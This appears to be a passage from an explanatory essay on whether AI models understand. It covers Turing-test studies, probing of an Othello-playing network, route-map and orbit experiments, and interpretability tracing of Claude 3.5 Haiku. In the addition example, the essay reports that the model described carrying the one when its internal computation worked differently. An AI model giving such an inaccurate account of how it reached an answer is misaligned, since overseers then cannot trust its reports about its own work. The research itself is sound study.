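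ELIZA, the negative control, fooled the judge in nearly a quarter of its games. If that is the chance of fooling a judge without understanding, and GPT-4.5's rate with the persona is the chance with it, then a system that understands is only about three times as likely to fool a given judge as one that doesn't. Many verdicts together show beyond doubt that GPT-4.5 with the persona was more convincing than ELIZA. But the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, and a few paragraphs about slang and shyness can hardly have doubled its understanding. The human participants understood English perfectly well, yet judges identified them as human in only 27 per cent of the games against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

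Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system seems, and so of whether it could stand in for a person in a short conversation without anyone noticing. They don't present the result as a direct measure of intelligence.

A test in Finland supports that reading. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. They gave the model the same description of the game that people received and asked it to write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. They also told it to match the length of the person's answers.

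In the final verdicts of 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model passed by the preregistered criterion, because the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. This criterion is easier to meet with fewer judges. Even if judges could identify the person 65 per cent of the time, the model would still pass a test with 36 judges about half the time. The pass is therefore fairly weak evidence that judges couldn't tell the difference, although the nearly even split gives no sign that they could.

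The judges' reasons are more informative. Half of the judges began by looking at the language, and many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. One mentioned a missing comma and a word like "gonna". When judges relied on such cues, they were wrong significantly more often than right. Looking for personal memories, tastes and feelings worked slightly better than chance. Looking for known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better still, but there were only 24 attempts, so that could have been luck.

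Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that the outcome depends on the judges as well as the system. They point to an earlier study in which second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, though nobody would infer from this that they didn't understand Finnish. In another study, with rock climbers as judges, a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. That failure is better evidence of what the model lacks, though it may lack experience of climbing rather than an understanding of it.

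### Inside a network that plays Othello

If a system's outputs fit several explanations, researchers can look at what happens between the input and the output. In a well-known example published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The researchers gave the model only sequences of moves, without the rules or a view of the board.

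The network almost never predicted an illegal move. It also did well on games with an opening that the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised the games. But its predictions alone didn't show whether it relied on surface patterns in the lists of moves or kept track of the board.

To find out, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate program, to read from the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) whether each square was empty, black or white. On new games, the probe was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of squares. As a control, they used the same kind of probe on an untrained network, where it was wrong about roughly a quarter of squares. The trained network's activations therefore contained the state of the board.

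However, a network can contain information without using it, so the researchers also changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for example with one disc flipped. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, which the network couldn't have seen in training. The intervention is much better evidence than the probe, because a network that didn't use its record of the board would have kept predicting the original moves.

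A probe's results depend on which property researchers use it to look for. Li's team needed a fairly complex probe to read the discs' colours. Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that a much simpler probe could read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the network represented the board relative to whose turn it was. A researcher who had tried only the simple probe with "black" and "white" might have concluded that the network did not clearly represent the board.

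Other researchers reported in 2024 that the network seemed to work out the board from many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than from one general rule for flipping discs. The network has a model of the board, but it may work out the position in a way no player would recognise.

### Good predictions from a bad map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that made excellent predictions had also recovered the structure behind them. They trained the network on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and nearly every turn it suggested was legal.

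Legal turns are weak evidence of an accurate map. In a version of Connect Four with columns a thousand spaces high, for example, a program that treats every column as always open will nearly always suggest a legal move, even though it doesn't keep track of the game.

Vafa and colleagues used two stricter checks. If two routes end at the same junction with the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different junctions, it should accept some continuations after one route that it rejects after the other. The network often failed these checks. The map reconstructed from its routes contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over others at impossible angles. Forced detours also caused many journeys to fail. A network trained on random routes handled detours much better, probably because those routes covered more of the city than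 sensible routes between popular places.

Both checks are behavioural tests, because they compare outputs without looking inside the network. They distinguish a map from a stock of familiar routes far better than counting legal turns does. Behaviour can reveal a good deal about internal structure if the tester knows what structure to look for.

A 2025 study, also led by Vafa, applied this idea to physics. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions extremely well. They then trained it briefly on a related task, predicting the force on a planet, to see how it generalised. A network that had discovered Newtonian mechanics should have needed only a few examples to learn this task. But the formula that best described this network's predictions was nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

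This is good evidence that the network hadn't found Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it understood nothing about orbits. Kepler would also have failed a test about forces, though on Queloz and Beckmann's account he had found real structure in the planets' movements. A fairer test of that kind of understanding would check whether the network had found anything as general as Kepler's laws. The changing formulas suggest that it may not have, but they are direct evidence only about force.

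### Which mechanisms count?

In 2025, Beckmann and Queloz proposed mechanistic indicators of understanding. At the simplest level, a network has a feature that responds to the same thing in many forms, such as a place mentioned by name, by description or in another language. At the next level, it connects features in ways that reflect facts about the world and updates those connections when the facts change, as the Othello network does with its board. At the highest level, it replaces memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them, as the small network that learned modular addition did when it stopped relying on stored sums.

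Most of the clearest examples come from small networks trained on a single task, and they may not carry over to large models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". So on this question, at least, the model used the state as an intermediate step and didn't simply associate "Dallas" with "Austin".

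The same team examined how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's shortcut of accepting a stated procedure would have failed here, because the model hadn't used the procedure it described, and nobody could have detected this from the correct answer.

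It is hard to say whether this way of adding shows understanding. The model doesn't look sums up in a table, and people also estimate a total and check its last digit. But it doesn't use the general method taught at school either. Tracing shows how the model adds, but people still have to decide whether that is enough for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz's levels offer one answer, though someone who rejects their account of understanding could accept all the experimental results and still disagree with that answer.

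Inspecting the mechanism also has practical limits. The Anthropic team said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interventions can push a network into states it would never reach in normal use, where its behaviour may not reflect how it usually works. Failing to find a representation is weak evidence that the network lacks it, as the probe for black and white discs showed.

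### Mechanisms or robust behaviour

Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to combine carefully designed behavioural experiments with studies of mechanisms, and to use each to guide the other. Looking inside a system can correct conclusions drawn from ordinary test scores, so their case doesn't depend on an exotic machine like Block's. The addition network's early mistakes, for example, hid the general method it was already learning.

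On the opposing view, "understanding" just means consistently competent behaviour. Shieber illustrates this with a man called Pietro, who has been chatting in perfect Italian for an hour. It would be silly for a friend to say that Pietro is only faking his fluency. Someone can fake a cold because a cold has a hidden cause as well as symptoms, but being fluent is nothing more than speaking fluently. People who accept the Turing test think intelligence is like fluency, while those who reject it think it is like a cold. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition treats understanding like fluency.

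The comparison assumes that the hour of conversation was a fair sample. If we learned that Pietro was repeating lines from an earpiece, we would withdraw the compliment, just as we did with Jones and his chess. A behaviourist can explain this without mentioning mechanisms, because Pietro would be lost if the earpiece failed. This explanation doesn't cover Block's table, which by definition never fails. The two sides do disagree about what the word means in that case.

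Behaviourists and their opponents disagree much less about systems that someone could actually build. Nobody can observe such a system in every situation, so a behaviourist also has to predict what it will do in untested ones, and knowing the mechanism helps with that. If a model adds by combining an estimate with a last digit, for example, a behaviourist has as much reason as anyone else to test it on long sums, where the middle digits must also be exact.
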